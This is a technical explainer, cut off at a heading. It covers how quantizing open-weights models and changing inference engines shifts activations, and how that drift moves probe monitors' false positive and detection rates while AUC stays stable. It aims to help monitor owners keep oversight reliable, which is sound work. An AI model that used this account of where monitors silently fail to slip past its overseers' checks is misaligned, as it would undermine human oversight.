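# How quantization and inference engines change the activation statistics of locally run open-weights models

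## Quantization, inference engines and activation monitors

An open-weights model is a language model whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. Developers usually distribute the weights as 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take a lot of memory. Even for a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 16-bit file that Kurt (2026) tested in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* is about 15 GiB. People who run models on their own machines therefore tend to use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in about eight or four bits. They run it with an inference engine, the software that carries out the model's computation, such as llama.cpp, vLLM or Hugging Face Transformers. Two engines can load identical weights and still produce slightly different numbers, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms.

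These changes need not matter to a user who only wants similar answers, but they may well matter to someone who monitors the model's internals. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the model computes on its way from input to output. An activation monitor computes a score from activations and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Most monitors are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers that a developer trains to predict some property of the text from the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how researchers turned probing from a diagnostic technique into a way of detecting high-stakes interactions and deceptive intent, partly because a probe reuses activations the model already computes and so adds little computation. But a developer who sets the threshold on the 16-bit model and then runs the monitor on a 4-bit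 copy is applying that threshold to scores computed from different activations.

### From text to alarm

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so a token's vector is a running sum of its initial vector and the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is a hidden state, typically a few thousand numbers long.

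The simple monitor in Shire and Kim (2026), *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, averages the hidden states at one layer over the prompt's tokens. It then standardises each coordinate, using means and standard deviations from the probe's training prompts, to get a vector z. The score is s = w·z + b, where the weights w and the offset b come from a logistic regression on a few thousand prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm if s is at least the threshold T.

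Shire and Kim choose T by scoring a further set of harmless prompts and taking the lowest threshold at which no more than 1% of them would raise an alarm. With 1,000 prompts, T is near the tenth-highest score. This step is called threshold calibration, and the 1% is the target false positive rate. Every number in the monitor (the means, the standard deviations, w, b and T) comes from one version of the model.

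### Rounding a block of weights

Most quantization methods divide the weights into small blocks and store one shared scale per block and a small integer per weight. To use the weights, the engine multiplies each integer by its block's scale. For example, a block might contain the four weights (0.8, −0.31, 0.12, 0.05) and use signed integers from −7 to 7, which fit in four bits. The largest weight maps to 7, so the scale is 0.8/7, or about 0.114.

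| | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weight | 0.8 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Divided by the scale | 7 | −2.71 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| Stored integer | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovered weight | 0.8 | −0.343 | 0.114 | 0 |

If the input to these weights is four ones, the output is the sum of the weights, which quantization lowers from 0.66 to 0.571, a fall of 13%. The error depends on the input. For (1, 0, 0, 0) there is no error, because the 0.8 weight is unchanged. For (1, −1, 1, −1) the output rises from 1.18 to 1.257. The same rounded weights can therefore raise an activation on one text and lower it on another.

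The example also shows how one large weight makes the rounding of its neighbours less accurate. Without the 0.8, the scale would be 0.31/7, and the weight 0.05 would be rounded to 0.044 instead of 0. Smaller blocks limit this effect but require storing more scales. The standard formats of llama.cpp use blocks of 32 weights, and GGUF, the file format for its models, offers several block types that arrange scales and offsets differently. As a first approximation, Kurt treats the rounding error as uniform within one step of the grid, which gives it a mean of zero and a variance proportional to the square of the step. Each additional bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

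Three formats are common. Int8 stores each weight as an 8-bit integer, which allows 256 levels. Int4 uses 4-bit integers, which allow 16 levels. NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat) also has 16 levels but spaces them more closely near zero, to suit weights that roughly follow a normal distribution.

Rounding each weight to the nearest level needs no data. Other methods, such as GPTQ, run sample text through the model to decide how to round. Practitioners also call this text calibration data, though it isn't used to calibrate an alarm threshold.

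### From weight error to activation error

Rounding the weights introduces a small error into the update that each layer adds to the residual stream. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) expresses the error in the hidden state after a given layer as the sum of the errors in all the updates up to that point. The paper also adds up the variances of these errors, which gives the exact variance of the total error only if the errors are uncorrelated. They usually won't be, because each layer after the first computes its update from an input that already contains errors.

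Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, separate the inherited error from the new one. They feed a clean hidden state through a quantized layer, which isolates the error that this layer introduces. Then they feed the quantized model's hidden state through the full-precision layer, which shows what happens to an error that arrives from below. Let R be the accumulated error relative to the signal (squared error divided by squared activation), Q the error that the current layer introduces and G the factor by which the layer changes the error it receives. Then, approximately:

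new R = G × R + Q

A layer with G = 1 passes the error on unchanged, one with G above 1 amplifies it, and one with G below 1 damps it. Small differences in G compound across layers. If the error starts at zero and each of ten layers adds Q = 0.001, R reaches 0.010 when G = 1 in every layer, 0.026 when G = 1.2, and about 0.0045 when G = 0.8.

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ. Inherited error made up most of the total in the early, middle and late thirds of the network. The smaller models amplified it through a long run of middle layers, while the larger ones mostly preserved it or damped it slightly. So the error that reaches a monitor depends on the layer it reads and the size of the model, as well as the bit width. Most people use more than 3 bits, though, and these error sizes should not be applied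 to 4-bit or 8-bit copies.

The effect of quantization also depends on the kind of text. Zhou and colleagues split the signal-to-noise ratio of a quantized module, in decibels, into M + S − N. M compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding error, S is the strength of the activations along the original weights, and N is their strength along the error. In the toy block, for example, the input (1, 0, 0, 0) had no component along the error, while (1, 1, 1, 1) had a large one. M is the same for every text, but N was largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, which therefore had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio of the three datasets they compared. Someone who measures drift (the difference between a statistic on the reference model and on the quantized one, for the same input) on encyclopedia articles may therefore underestimate it for mathematics.

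### Rounding activations as well

Everything so far concerns weight-only quantization, which stores weights in a few bits and keeps activations in 16-bit or higher precision. llama.cpp's formats are weight-only, although Kurt notes that some of its routines briefly round activations to eight bits inside a single operation. Weight-and-activation quantization rounds both the weights and the inputs to each matrix multiplication, so the hardware can multiply them in low precision.

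Activations are hard to round accurately because a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest. For the input (10, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the toy block's exact output is 7.891, and with rounded weights it is 7.863. If the input is then rounded to the same 15 levels with one shared scale, the 10 takes the top level and the other three coordinates become zero, losing any information they held. The output is then 8.0, and the error is roughly four times as large.

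Real models have activation coordinates that are much larger than the rest. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) captured the inputs to the weight matrices of a 27-billion-parameter model and compared the largest coordinate with the root mean square of all of them. The median ratio across layers ranged from 48 to 368, depending on the type of matrix. Even so, rounding only the activations to a 4-bit floating-point format caused a relative error of 7.5% to 9.2%, a little less than the 10.5% to 11.9% from rounding only the weights. The format handles values in blocks of 16, so an outlier can make rounding less accurate only for the other values in its block.

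A coarser scheme, with one fixed scale per activation tensor, did much worse in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026). With 4-bit weights alone, the top search result changed for 20–30% of queries. Adding 8-bit activations raised that share to 56–60%. The models and measures of these two studies differ too much to attribute the whole difference to block size, but a monitor's owner can clearly learn very little from the label "8-bit activations" without the details of the scaling. Other methods spread out the outliers by rescaling or rotating the activations before rounding.

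### Detectable change, ranking and the threshold

Quantization changes activations in ways that are easy to detect. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) ran the same prompts through 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of several models and trained a linear classifier to identify which copy produced the last token's hidden state. The classifier did no better than chance before the first quantized layer but was almost always right immediately after it.

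The drift that the classifier detected may barely affect a monitor's probe. The classifier could use whichever of thousands of directions best separated the copies, but the probe's score depends on one direction that its developer fixed earlier. For example, when Shire and Kim ran identical Mistral-7B weights on two types of GPU, the activations matched bit for bit at only one of 17 layers, but the false positive rate at the old threshold stayed within 0.3% of its former value.

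Published results suggest that quantization has little effect on how well a monitor's scores rank harmful inputs above harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two models, froze them, and applied them to quantized copies in five formats. Over 840 combinations of model, property, format, layer and random seed, the median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.006, depending on the family of formats. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found no drop from quantization alone comparable to the drop from fine-tuning.

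A monitor's error rates at a fixed threshold can change even when its AUC does not. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, which gives 1% false positives. Harmful inputs' scores have the same spread and a mean two standard deviations higher. If quantization adds the same amount to every score, the AUC stays the same, but the false positive and detection rates at that threshold change.

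| Shift of all scores (standard deviations) | False positive rate | Harmful inputs caught | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +0.25 | 1.9% | 47% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |

Adding a constant to every score preserves which score in each pair is higher, so the AUC stays the same, but the false positive rate changes a lot. A 1% threshold is in the tail, where a small upward shift adds many inputs relative to the few already above it. The rate also depends on the spread of the harmless scores. If they are normally distributed with a new mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new rate is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution beyond (T − μ)/σ, where T is the threshold. For example, if the mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by a tenth, the rate rises from 1% to 1.7%.

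*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) reports a similar test on artificial scores. A uniform shift left the AUC unchanged to machine precision, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal had weakened relative to the noise, which also lowers the AUC. Because the scores were artificial, the results show that such shifts can harm accuracy but not how often real quantized models produce them.

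Real models can behave this way under larger changes. Shire and Kim carried frozen probes and thresholds from one public release of a model to the next, for instance from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC moved by less than 0.006. Duan found AUC changes of about that size under quantization and read them as near-harmless, but did not report the false positive rate at a threshold carried over from the 16-bit model, so it is unclear how much quantization changes that rate. A new release alters a model far more than rounding does, so quantization probably moves the scores less, but this still needs to be measured.

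The mean and spread of the harmless scores appear to be the right things to measure. Shire and Kim could use those two numbers alone to account for the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons. Individual decisions also flip predictably, mostly near the threshold. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026), which studied voice-matching networks rather than language models, found that at 2 bits, 24% of trials within 0.01 of the threshold flipped to the wrong decision, compared with 0.016% of trials at least 0.1 away.

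Thresholds can also miss their target false-alarm rate when the model hasn't changed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds for 10% false alarms on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, but two monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. If a quantization study compared the 4-bit model's rate with the target instead of with the 16-bit model's rate on the same inputs, this kind of excess would look like an effect of quantization. The sample must also be large enough. By Gao's formula, 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless examples, and a 1% target requires at least 299.

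### The statistics to follow

Researchers have tracked quite different quantities under the heading of activation changes:

- the norm, or length, of a hidden state;
- the variance of activations, over coordinates or over inputs;
- the largest coordinate, often relative to the root mean square;
- the share of active units, meaning neurons whose output is not close to zero;
- the direction of a hidden state, or of the difference between two groups of them, which researchers usually compare by cosine similarity;
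- the probe score;
- the feature activation, the output of one unit in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to break hidden states into many components of which only a few are active at a time.

The same change to a hidden state can affect its norm, its direction and a probe's score by different amounts. Take a hidden state (3, 4, 0, 0) with norm 5. If quantization turns it into (3.3, 4.4, 0, 0), the norm rises by 10% and the direction stays the same. If it becomes (4, 3, 0, 0), the norm is still 5 and the cosine with the original is 0.96. The score of a probe that uses only the first coordinate rises from 3 to 3.3 in the first case and to 4 in the second, while the score of a probe that uses only the third coordinate stays at 0 in both.

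A statistic that barely changes under quantization is poor evidence that other statistics don't change. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted inactive neurons in the first layer of OPT-6.7B and found 23.35% at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. Probe scores could have shifted by almost any amount while those counts stayed nearly the same. Two estimates of the same direction from different samples already differ somewhat, so Varshney argues that the cosine between a 16-bit direction and a quantized one means little unless the researcher also reports that baseline difference.

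### Models without a 16-bit reference

All of these comparisons require a reference model, the higher-precision original of the quantized copy. Some developers release weights only in low precision, which leaves nothing to compare with. Converting those weights to 16-bit stores the rounded values in a wider format but does not restore the lost precision. In the toy block, for example, nobody can tell from the recovered 0 that the weight was originally 0.05.

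Monitoring is in one way simpler for a model released in low precision. The monitor's developer has to train the probe and set the threshold on the same low-precision weights that people will run, so the calibration conditions match those in use. They no longer match if a user quantizes the release again, for example into a smaller GGUF file, or loads it in a different engine. The published low-precision model then becomes the reference.

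## GGUF models in llama.cpp: arithmetic, recorded statistics and measured drift

If a user downloads a model from Hugging Face through llama.cpp without naming a quantization, llama.cpp chooses the file labelled Q4_K_M when the repository has one. The manual for *llama-debug*, llama.cpp's tool for printing a model's internal values, lists this default. Q4_K_M is therefore a sensible first format to test a monitor on. The file holds nearly five bits per weight, despite the 4 in its label, and some of llama.cpp's routines also round the activations, which the label doesn't indicate.

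### What the file holds

A GGUF file stores each weight matrix in one of several block types. The simplest, Q8_0, stores 32 weights as 8-bit integers with one 16-bit scale, for a total of 272 bits, or 8.5 per weight. Kurt's Q8_0 copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 46.87% smaller than the 16-bit file, which also comes to 8.5 bits per weight. Q4_0 has the same layout with 4-bit integers from −8 to 7. Q4_1 adds a minimum to each block and recovers a weight as scale × integer + minimum, with integers from 0 to 15. The minimum helps when a block's weights are not centered near zero. If they all lie between 0.1 and 0.4, Q4_0 needs a step of 0.05 to reach the largest one, but Q4_1 can cover the range in steps of 0.02.

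The newer K types use super-blocks of 256 weights. Q4_K divides a super-block into eight groups of 32, each with its own scale and minimum. To save space, it stores these sixteen numbers in 6 bits each and adds two 16-bit numbers that convert them back. With the 4-bit weights, the total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 per weight.

Q4_K_M specifies a mix of block types for a whole file. llama.cpp stores most matrices as Q4_K but uses the 6-bit type Q6_K for the output head, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. It also uses Q6_K for about half of the attention value matrices and about half of the matrices that write feed-forward results back to the residual stream. These matrices get the extra bits because rounding errors in them tend to do more harm than errors elsewhere. For Llama-3.1-8B the mix averages 4.89 bits per weight, which exactly matches the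 size of Kurt's Q4_K_M file. Because only some layers get the 6-bit matrices, the rounding error that enters the residual stream varies from layer to layer.

Two files with the same label can also contain different weights. llama.cpp documents an optional step that runs sample text through the 16-bit model to produce an importance matrix, which the quantizer uses to weight rounding errors. Kurt varied only the format name and used no such matrix, but someone who uploads a Q4_K_M file may well have used one, made from any text they chose. If a developer resets a monitor's threshold on one Q4_K_M file, the new threshold applies only to that file, so it is better to record the file's checksum than its label.

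### One matrix multiplication

To compute one output of a matrix multiplication, the engine multiplies a row of weights by the incoming activations, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. When the weights are stored in a block type, it can do this one block at a time. For example, the toy block from the previous section has stored integers (7, −3, 1, 0) and scale 0.8/7. If the input is (10, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the activations stay in floating point, the engine multiplies them by the integers and adds the products to get 70 − 1.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 68.8, then multiplies by the scale to get 7.863. It does the same for every block in the row and adds the results.

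According to Kurt, the routines that round activations start by converting them to a type such as Q8_0. In the example, the activations would have a scale of 10/127 and integers (127, 6, 4, 3). The sum of products is then 889 − 18 + 4 = 875, and multiplying by both scales gives 7.874. Rounding the weights lowered the output by 0.028 from its exact value of 7.891, and rounding the activations happened to raise it by 0.011.

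So running a "weight-only" file can involve quantized activations as well as quantized weights. The extra rounding is mild because it keeps eight bits and gives every 32 values their own scale. But whether it happens depends on the routine, which is determined by the hardware and the build, not the file. Kurt doesn't list which hardware backends round activations. Anyone who sets a threshold with llama.cpp on a CPU and then runs the monitor on a GPU should compare the two sets of scores first.

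Users can also choose to round some activations. During generation, the engine caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. By default llama.cpp stores this cache in 16-bit floats, but it accepts types down to 4 bits, with separate settings for keys and values. Rounding errors in the cache persist because the engine reuses the stored keys and values for every later token. A model with exact 16-bit weights can therefore drift if its user has chosen a 4-bit cache, and the name of the model file doesn't show that setting.

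### What llama-imatrix records

llama.cpp already comes with a tool that collects activation statistics. This is llama-imatrix, the program that produces importance matrices. Its source code, llama.cpp's *imatrix.cpp*, shows how it works in build 6641. For each weight matrix in the model's layers, the tool takes the incoming activation vector for every token, squares each coordinate and adds the square to a running total for that coordinate. Dividing by the number of tokens gives each coordinate's mean square. Nearly all the summary statistics for a matrix are computations on this list of mean squares:

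- their sum, minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation;
- the share of coordinates whose mean square is above 0.00001, which the tool labels "active";
- the entropy of the list, which is high if many coordinates contribute equally to the sum and low if a few supply most of it;
- the share of coordinates more than one standard deviation above the mean.

To compare layers, the tool computes the cosine similarity between the summed squares for a matrix and those for the corresponding matrix in the previous layer.

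The maximum is easy to misread. It is the largest mean over tokens, not the largest squared activation that occurred. A coordinate that is 100 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest has a mean square of 1, the same as a coordinate that is always 1. More generally, very different activations can leave the same record:

| One coordinate on four tokens | Mean square | Mean | Largest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
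| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 |

Suppose a probe's score equals this coordinate. If the probe averages over tokens, as Shire and Kim's does, it gives the three texts scores of 3, 0 and 1.5. If it scores each token and raises an alarm at 5, only the last text triggers the alarm. Quantization could turn any of these rows into any other without changing the recorded 9.

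Squaring also weakens the layer comparison. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, but their squares are identical and have a cosine of 1. llama.cpp's documentation warns about this case and says that statistics on squared activations are less reliable than those on raw values. Contributors have proposed an option to use raw activations, but the documentation for build 8461 doesn't list it, so that build's statistics are presumably based on squares.

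The recorded statistics also depend on where the tool measures. In a Llama-type model, each layer divides the hidden state by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight before the attention and feed-forward blocks. If quantization made a hidden state 10% longer without changing its direction, the recorded inputs to those blocks would stay the same, but a probe's score on the raw hidden state, excluding its offset, would grow by 10%. When recording ordinary matrix multiplications, llama.cpp also skips batches of fewer than 16 tokens, so a single conversation generated one token at a time would leave almost no record. The tool reads the activations as 32-bit floats before the multiplication starts, so any 8-bit rounding inside the routine affects only the statistics for later matrices.

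To calculate the mean and variance of a monitor's score on harmless prompts, its owner needs more than the mean squares that llama-imatrix records. If the score is s = w·h + b for a hidden state h, its mean depends on the signed mean of each coordinate of h, and its variance is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. For example, suppose a probe adds two coordinates that each have mean zero and variance 1. The variance of the score is 4 if they always move together, 2 if they are independent and 0 if they always move in opposite directions, but llama-imatrix would record the same two numbers in all three cases.

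Recording the score itself is simpler. A count, a sum and a sum of squares over harmless prompts are enough to compute the mean and standard deviation, which accounted for most of the change in false positive rates in Shire and Kim's comparisons. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever any single token crosses the threshold, the owner should instead record the highest token score in each prompt. In both cases it also helps to keep the individual scores near the threshold, because the tail may not be normally distributed.

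The llama-debug tool can print hidden states and other tensors for a given prompt and filter them by name, which is enough to check a few examples against the 16-bit model. It can also save embeddings, but llama.cpp scales each embedding to a Euclidean length of 1 by default, which removes any drift in the norm. Measuring that drift requires turning the scaling off.

### Scale, shape and the output head

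*PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) measured drift in GGUF files directly. It compared seven models of about 8 billion parameters with quantized copies of each on five question sets, using 512 examples per set. For every token of the correct answer, it recorded the vector that the model passes to its output head. The original and quantized models received the same prompt and the same correct answer, so the tokens match one to one and differences in generated text don't affect the comparison.

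Let h be the vector from the reference model for one token and h′ the vector from the quantized copy. Lin and Sun define ρ as the root-mean-square length of the h vectors, and ρ′ likewise for h′. Their similarity Ω is the average of h·h′ over all tokens, divided by ρρ′. If you expand the squared difference and average it, you get

mean of |h − h′|² = (ρ − ρ′)² + 2ρρ′(1 − Ω)

The first term, the scale part, measures how much the vectors' overall length has changed. The second, the shape part, covers everything else. In the first example from the previous section, (3, 4, 0, 0) becomes (3.3, 4.4, 0, 0), so the scale part is 0.25 and the shape part is zero. In the second, it becomes (4, 3, 0, 0), so the scale part is zero, Ω is 0.96 and the shape part is 2 × 25 × 0.04 = 2.

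A third part concerns the output head, which llama.cpp quantizes along with the rest, so the copy would compute different output scores even from identical vectors. Lin and Sun multiply the root-mean-square difference in scores by √2, and multiply the square root of the scale and shape parts by a constant that depends on the reference head (2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.46 for Qwen3-8B-Base). The sum of the two results is an upper bound on the change in the model's average loss.

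The table gives Ω for two base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The error, calculated from Lin and Sun's figures, is the root-mean-square difference between h and h′ as a share of ρ. The last column for each model shows how much of the bound comes from the head.

| GGUF type | Llama-3.1-8B: Ω | Error | Head's share | Qwen3-8B-Base: Ω | Error | Head's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
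| Q8_0 | 0.9989 | 5% | 26% | 0.9999 | 1% | 69% |
| Q6_K | 0.9946 | 10% | 33% | 0.9996 | 3% | 73% |
| Q5_K_M | 0.9913 | 13% | 28% | 0.9991 | 4% | 63% |
| Q4_K_M | 0.9765 | 22% | 19% | 0.9984 | 6% | 57% |
| Q3_K_M | 0.9414 | 34% | 13% | 0.9927 | 12% | 38% |
| Q2_K | 0.7751 | 68% | 7% | 0.9815 | 19% | 28% |

Shape accounts for nearly all the drift in the vectors, so a check that compared only norms would miss most of it. On Llama-3.1-8B at Q2_K, the scale part is about 24 and the shape part about 9,000. Lengths grew by 1% or less from Q8_0 to Q3_K_M and by 3.5% at Q2_K. The largest change in length for Qwen3-8B-Base was at Q2_K on GSM8K, where ρ rose from 273 to 318, but the shape part was still more than four times as large as the scale part.

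However, the lengths are stable partly because Lin and Sun measured them just after the final normalisation. In these models, that step fixes the vector's root mean square, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so the length can change only if the vector shifts towards coordinates with larger or smaller weights. Their result therefore doesn't show that norms in the residual stream are equally stable.

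The head term on Llama-3.1-8B is 6.0 at Q8_0 and between 18.8 and 19.6 from Q6_K down to Q2_K, as one would expect if those last five files all store the head in the same 6-bit type. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it makes up over half the bound down to Q4_K_M. Lin and Sun conclude that people should quantize the head more gently, which is sensible if the aim is to preserve the model's predictions. But a probe on hidden states never uses the head, so only the feature part of the bound is relevant to a monitor. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, the head accounted for three quarters of the bound for Qwen3-8B-Base at Q6_K, while the hidden-state vectors had moved by only 2.6%.

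### How far the same label can mislead

The drift at a given GGUF type varies widely between models. At Q4_K_M on MMLU, the error across the seven models ranges from 6% for Qwen3-8B-Base to 34% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all three pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned version drifted more, though only slightly for Ministral. Lin and Sun downloaded the files from several uploaders, who may have quantized them with different settings, so tuning may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who tested a monitor on the base model would probably have underestimated the drift in the version people chat with.

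The error also depends on the text, in ways that differ between models. For Llama-3.1-8B at Q4_K_M, it was 22% on MMLU and 16% on GSM8K. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it was 6% on MMLU and 14% on GSM8K. Zhou and colleagues also found that degradation was largest on mathematics problems in their Qwen3 models, but the Llama figures suggest that this isn't a general rule. Part of the difference may arise because an MMLU answer is a single token, while a GSM8K answer is a full worked solution.

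GGUF did rather well against other formats of similar nominal width. On Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU, the errors were:

- 5% for Q8_0 and 15% for the 8-bit format of bitsandbytes, a library that quantizes models as it loads them;
- 22% for Q4_K_M, 38% for 4-bit GPTQ and 43% for NF4.

The 8-bit bitsandbytes copy thus drifted more than the 5-bit GGUF file. The bitsandbytes format also rounds the inputs to its matrix multiplications, which may explain some of the gap. Q4_K_M benefits from its extra bits. Drift measurements also need to specify the 16-bit format of the reference, because converting Llama-3.1-8B from bfloat16 to float16 caused an error of 1.7%.

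It is unclear from Lin and Sun's description of their setup whether llama.cpp's own routines did the arithmetic for the GGUF files. Other engines can expand the weights to 16 or 32 bits before computing. If that happened, the figures don't include the effect of any 8-bit rounding of activations inside llama.cpp, and llama.cpp users might see somewhat more drift.

None of these errors converts directly into a false positive rate. The previous section's monitor has normally distributed scores and a 1% false positive rate. If the error along the probe's direction is 22% of the scores' standard deviation, the rate becomes 1.8% when every score rises by that amount, 0.5% when every score falls by it, and about 1.15% when the error has mean zero and is independent of the score. Ω would be the same in all three cases. The error along the probe's direction could also be much larger or smaller than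 22%, because the overall figure pools thousands of directions. Lin and Sun also measured vectors from the very end of the network, whereas many probes read a middle layer.

Lin and Sun use their bound mainly to rank quantized copies. Over both models in the table and all five question sets, the rank correlation between the bound and the actual change in loss averaged 0.875, no better than the 0.899 reached by each of two older similarity measures. The bound greatly overestimates the size of the change. For Llama-3.1-8B at Q4_K_M on MMLU, it is 98, while the loss changed by 0.036. A variant of the bound ranked the copies of Llama-3.1-8B as well with 8 examples per question set as with 512, while ranking by the loss itself needed 128 examples to match it. A monitor's owner could use this variant to decide which GGUF files to test first, but would still have to measure the false positive rate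 on several hundred harmless prompts.

### Drift by layer

*RDQ* (Singh, 2026) measured drift in LLaMA-3-8B by comparing the distribution of the residual stream after each layer with the 16-bit distribution. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With plain rounding to 3 bits, drift grew 355-fold from the first layer to the last. This test rounded the weights in groups of 128 and did not use a GGUF type.

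Singh added up the divergences over all the layers and compared this total drift with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (the exponential of its average loss per token). Across six quantization methods at 3 and 4 bits, plus the 16-bit model, total drift and the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.999. This correlation is based on at most 13 points. Two of them, GPTQ and plain rounding at 3 bits, have perplexities of 16.5 and 14.1, while all the others are below 9. Two such extreme points can produce a very high correlation almost regardless of how the rest are arranged. The points also include Singh's own method, which is explicitly designed to reduce drift by quantizing the layers in order and fitting each one to the activations that the already quantized layers produce.

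There are other reasons to be cautious about Singh's results. Singh reports that 27 of the 32 layers fail a test of normality but lists six that pass, when only five should. At 4 bits, plain rounding beats GPTQ, AWQ, SpinQuant and LeanQuant by more than a full point of perplexity, which is hard to believe because those methods were designed to improve on plain rounding. According to the setup section, some baselines are published numbers, so they may not be comparable. It seems reasonable to accept that drift accumulates with depth, as Zhou and colleagues also found, and to ignore the third decimal place of the correlation.

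The paper also reports that the variance of the residual stream grows across the layers of LLaMA-3-8B, from about 0.0001 in early layers to about 0.65 in late ones. That is a factor of about 6,500, so the "6.548×" in the body should be 6,548×, as in the abstract, with a comma instead of a decimal point.

A variance of 0.0001 in an early layer is a standard deviation of 0.01, and a variance of 0.65 in a late layer is a standard deviation of about 0.8. An error of 0.01 in a coordinate is therefore as large as the typical variation in the early layer but only about 1% of it in the late one. Taken alone, this growth in variance suggests that late layers are less sensitive to quantization error, since the same absolute error matters less there, although Singh interprets it the opposite way. Late layers could still be worse because they inherit error from earlier ones. Someone choosing a layer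 for a probe should therefore divide the drift at each layer by the spread of the scores there before comparing layers.

Singh's divergence has one advantage over a token-by-token comparison for estimating how quantization affects a probe's false positive rate, because that rate depends only on the distribution of scores on harmless prompts. If two harmless prompts swap scores after quantization, the rate stays the same, even though both hidden states have changed. But Singh measured the divergence for the residual stream as a whole, not for the probe's scores.

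### Benchmark scores and drift

Most people choosing a GGUF file look at benchmark scores or perplexity. Kurt's and Lin and Sun's studies both include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results can be compared. They used different files and prompts, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. The error columns are again calculated from Lin and Sun's figures, and the scores and perplexities are Kurt's.

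| Type | Error on MMLU | MMLU score | Error on GSM8K | GSM8K score | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | – | 63.50 | – | 77.63 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 9% | 63.43 | 4% | 77.48 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 12% | 63.17 | 7% | 78.17 | 7.35 |
| Q5_K_M | 17% | 62.80 | 11% | 78.54 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 34% | 62.43 | 19% | 77.41 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_M | 53% | 62.01 | 32% | 73.16 | 7.96 |

On MMLU, the error in the final vectors reaches 53% while the score falls by 1.5 points. On GSM8K, Q5_K_M scores best, although it drifted more than Q8_0 or Q6_K. With about 1,300 problems, the standard error of a GSM8K score is a little over one point, so the scores down to Q4_K_M are indistinguishable from the 16-bit model's. Scores can hold steady while the vectors drift because a benchmark counts only whether the final answer is right. The vector can move a long way before a different answer gets the highest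 score, but the probe's threshold stays fixed as the vector moves.

Perplexity rises steadily in the table and is the better warning sign, although it can miss damage to individual features inside the model. Average loss can also hide drift, because quantization makes some tokens easier to predict and others harder, and the changes partly cancel. In Lin and Sun's figures for Qwen3-8B-Base on ARC, a set of science questions, going from Q4_K_M to Q3_K_M roughly doubled the error in the vectors, from 6% to 13%, while the change in loss relative to the 16-bit model fell from 0.088 to 0.011. On SQuAD, the loss of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B changed by 0.132 at Q4_K_M but by only 0.014 at Q2_K, where Ω had dropped to 0.81. Someone looking only at loss would think an old threshold was safer to keep with the 2-bit file.

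## Quantization methods that rescale or rotate activations

The activation drift in GGUF files comes from rounding. Some other methods also rescale or rotate the activations before rounding them, so that a few very large coordinates cause less error. This transformation cancels inside the network and doesn't change the output, but a probe that reads the activations before the cancellation receives different values. Its score can change far more than it would from rounding, although the probe's owner can undo the transformation exactly if they know the rotation matrix or the scales.

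### Large activation coordinates

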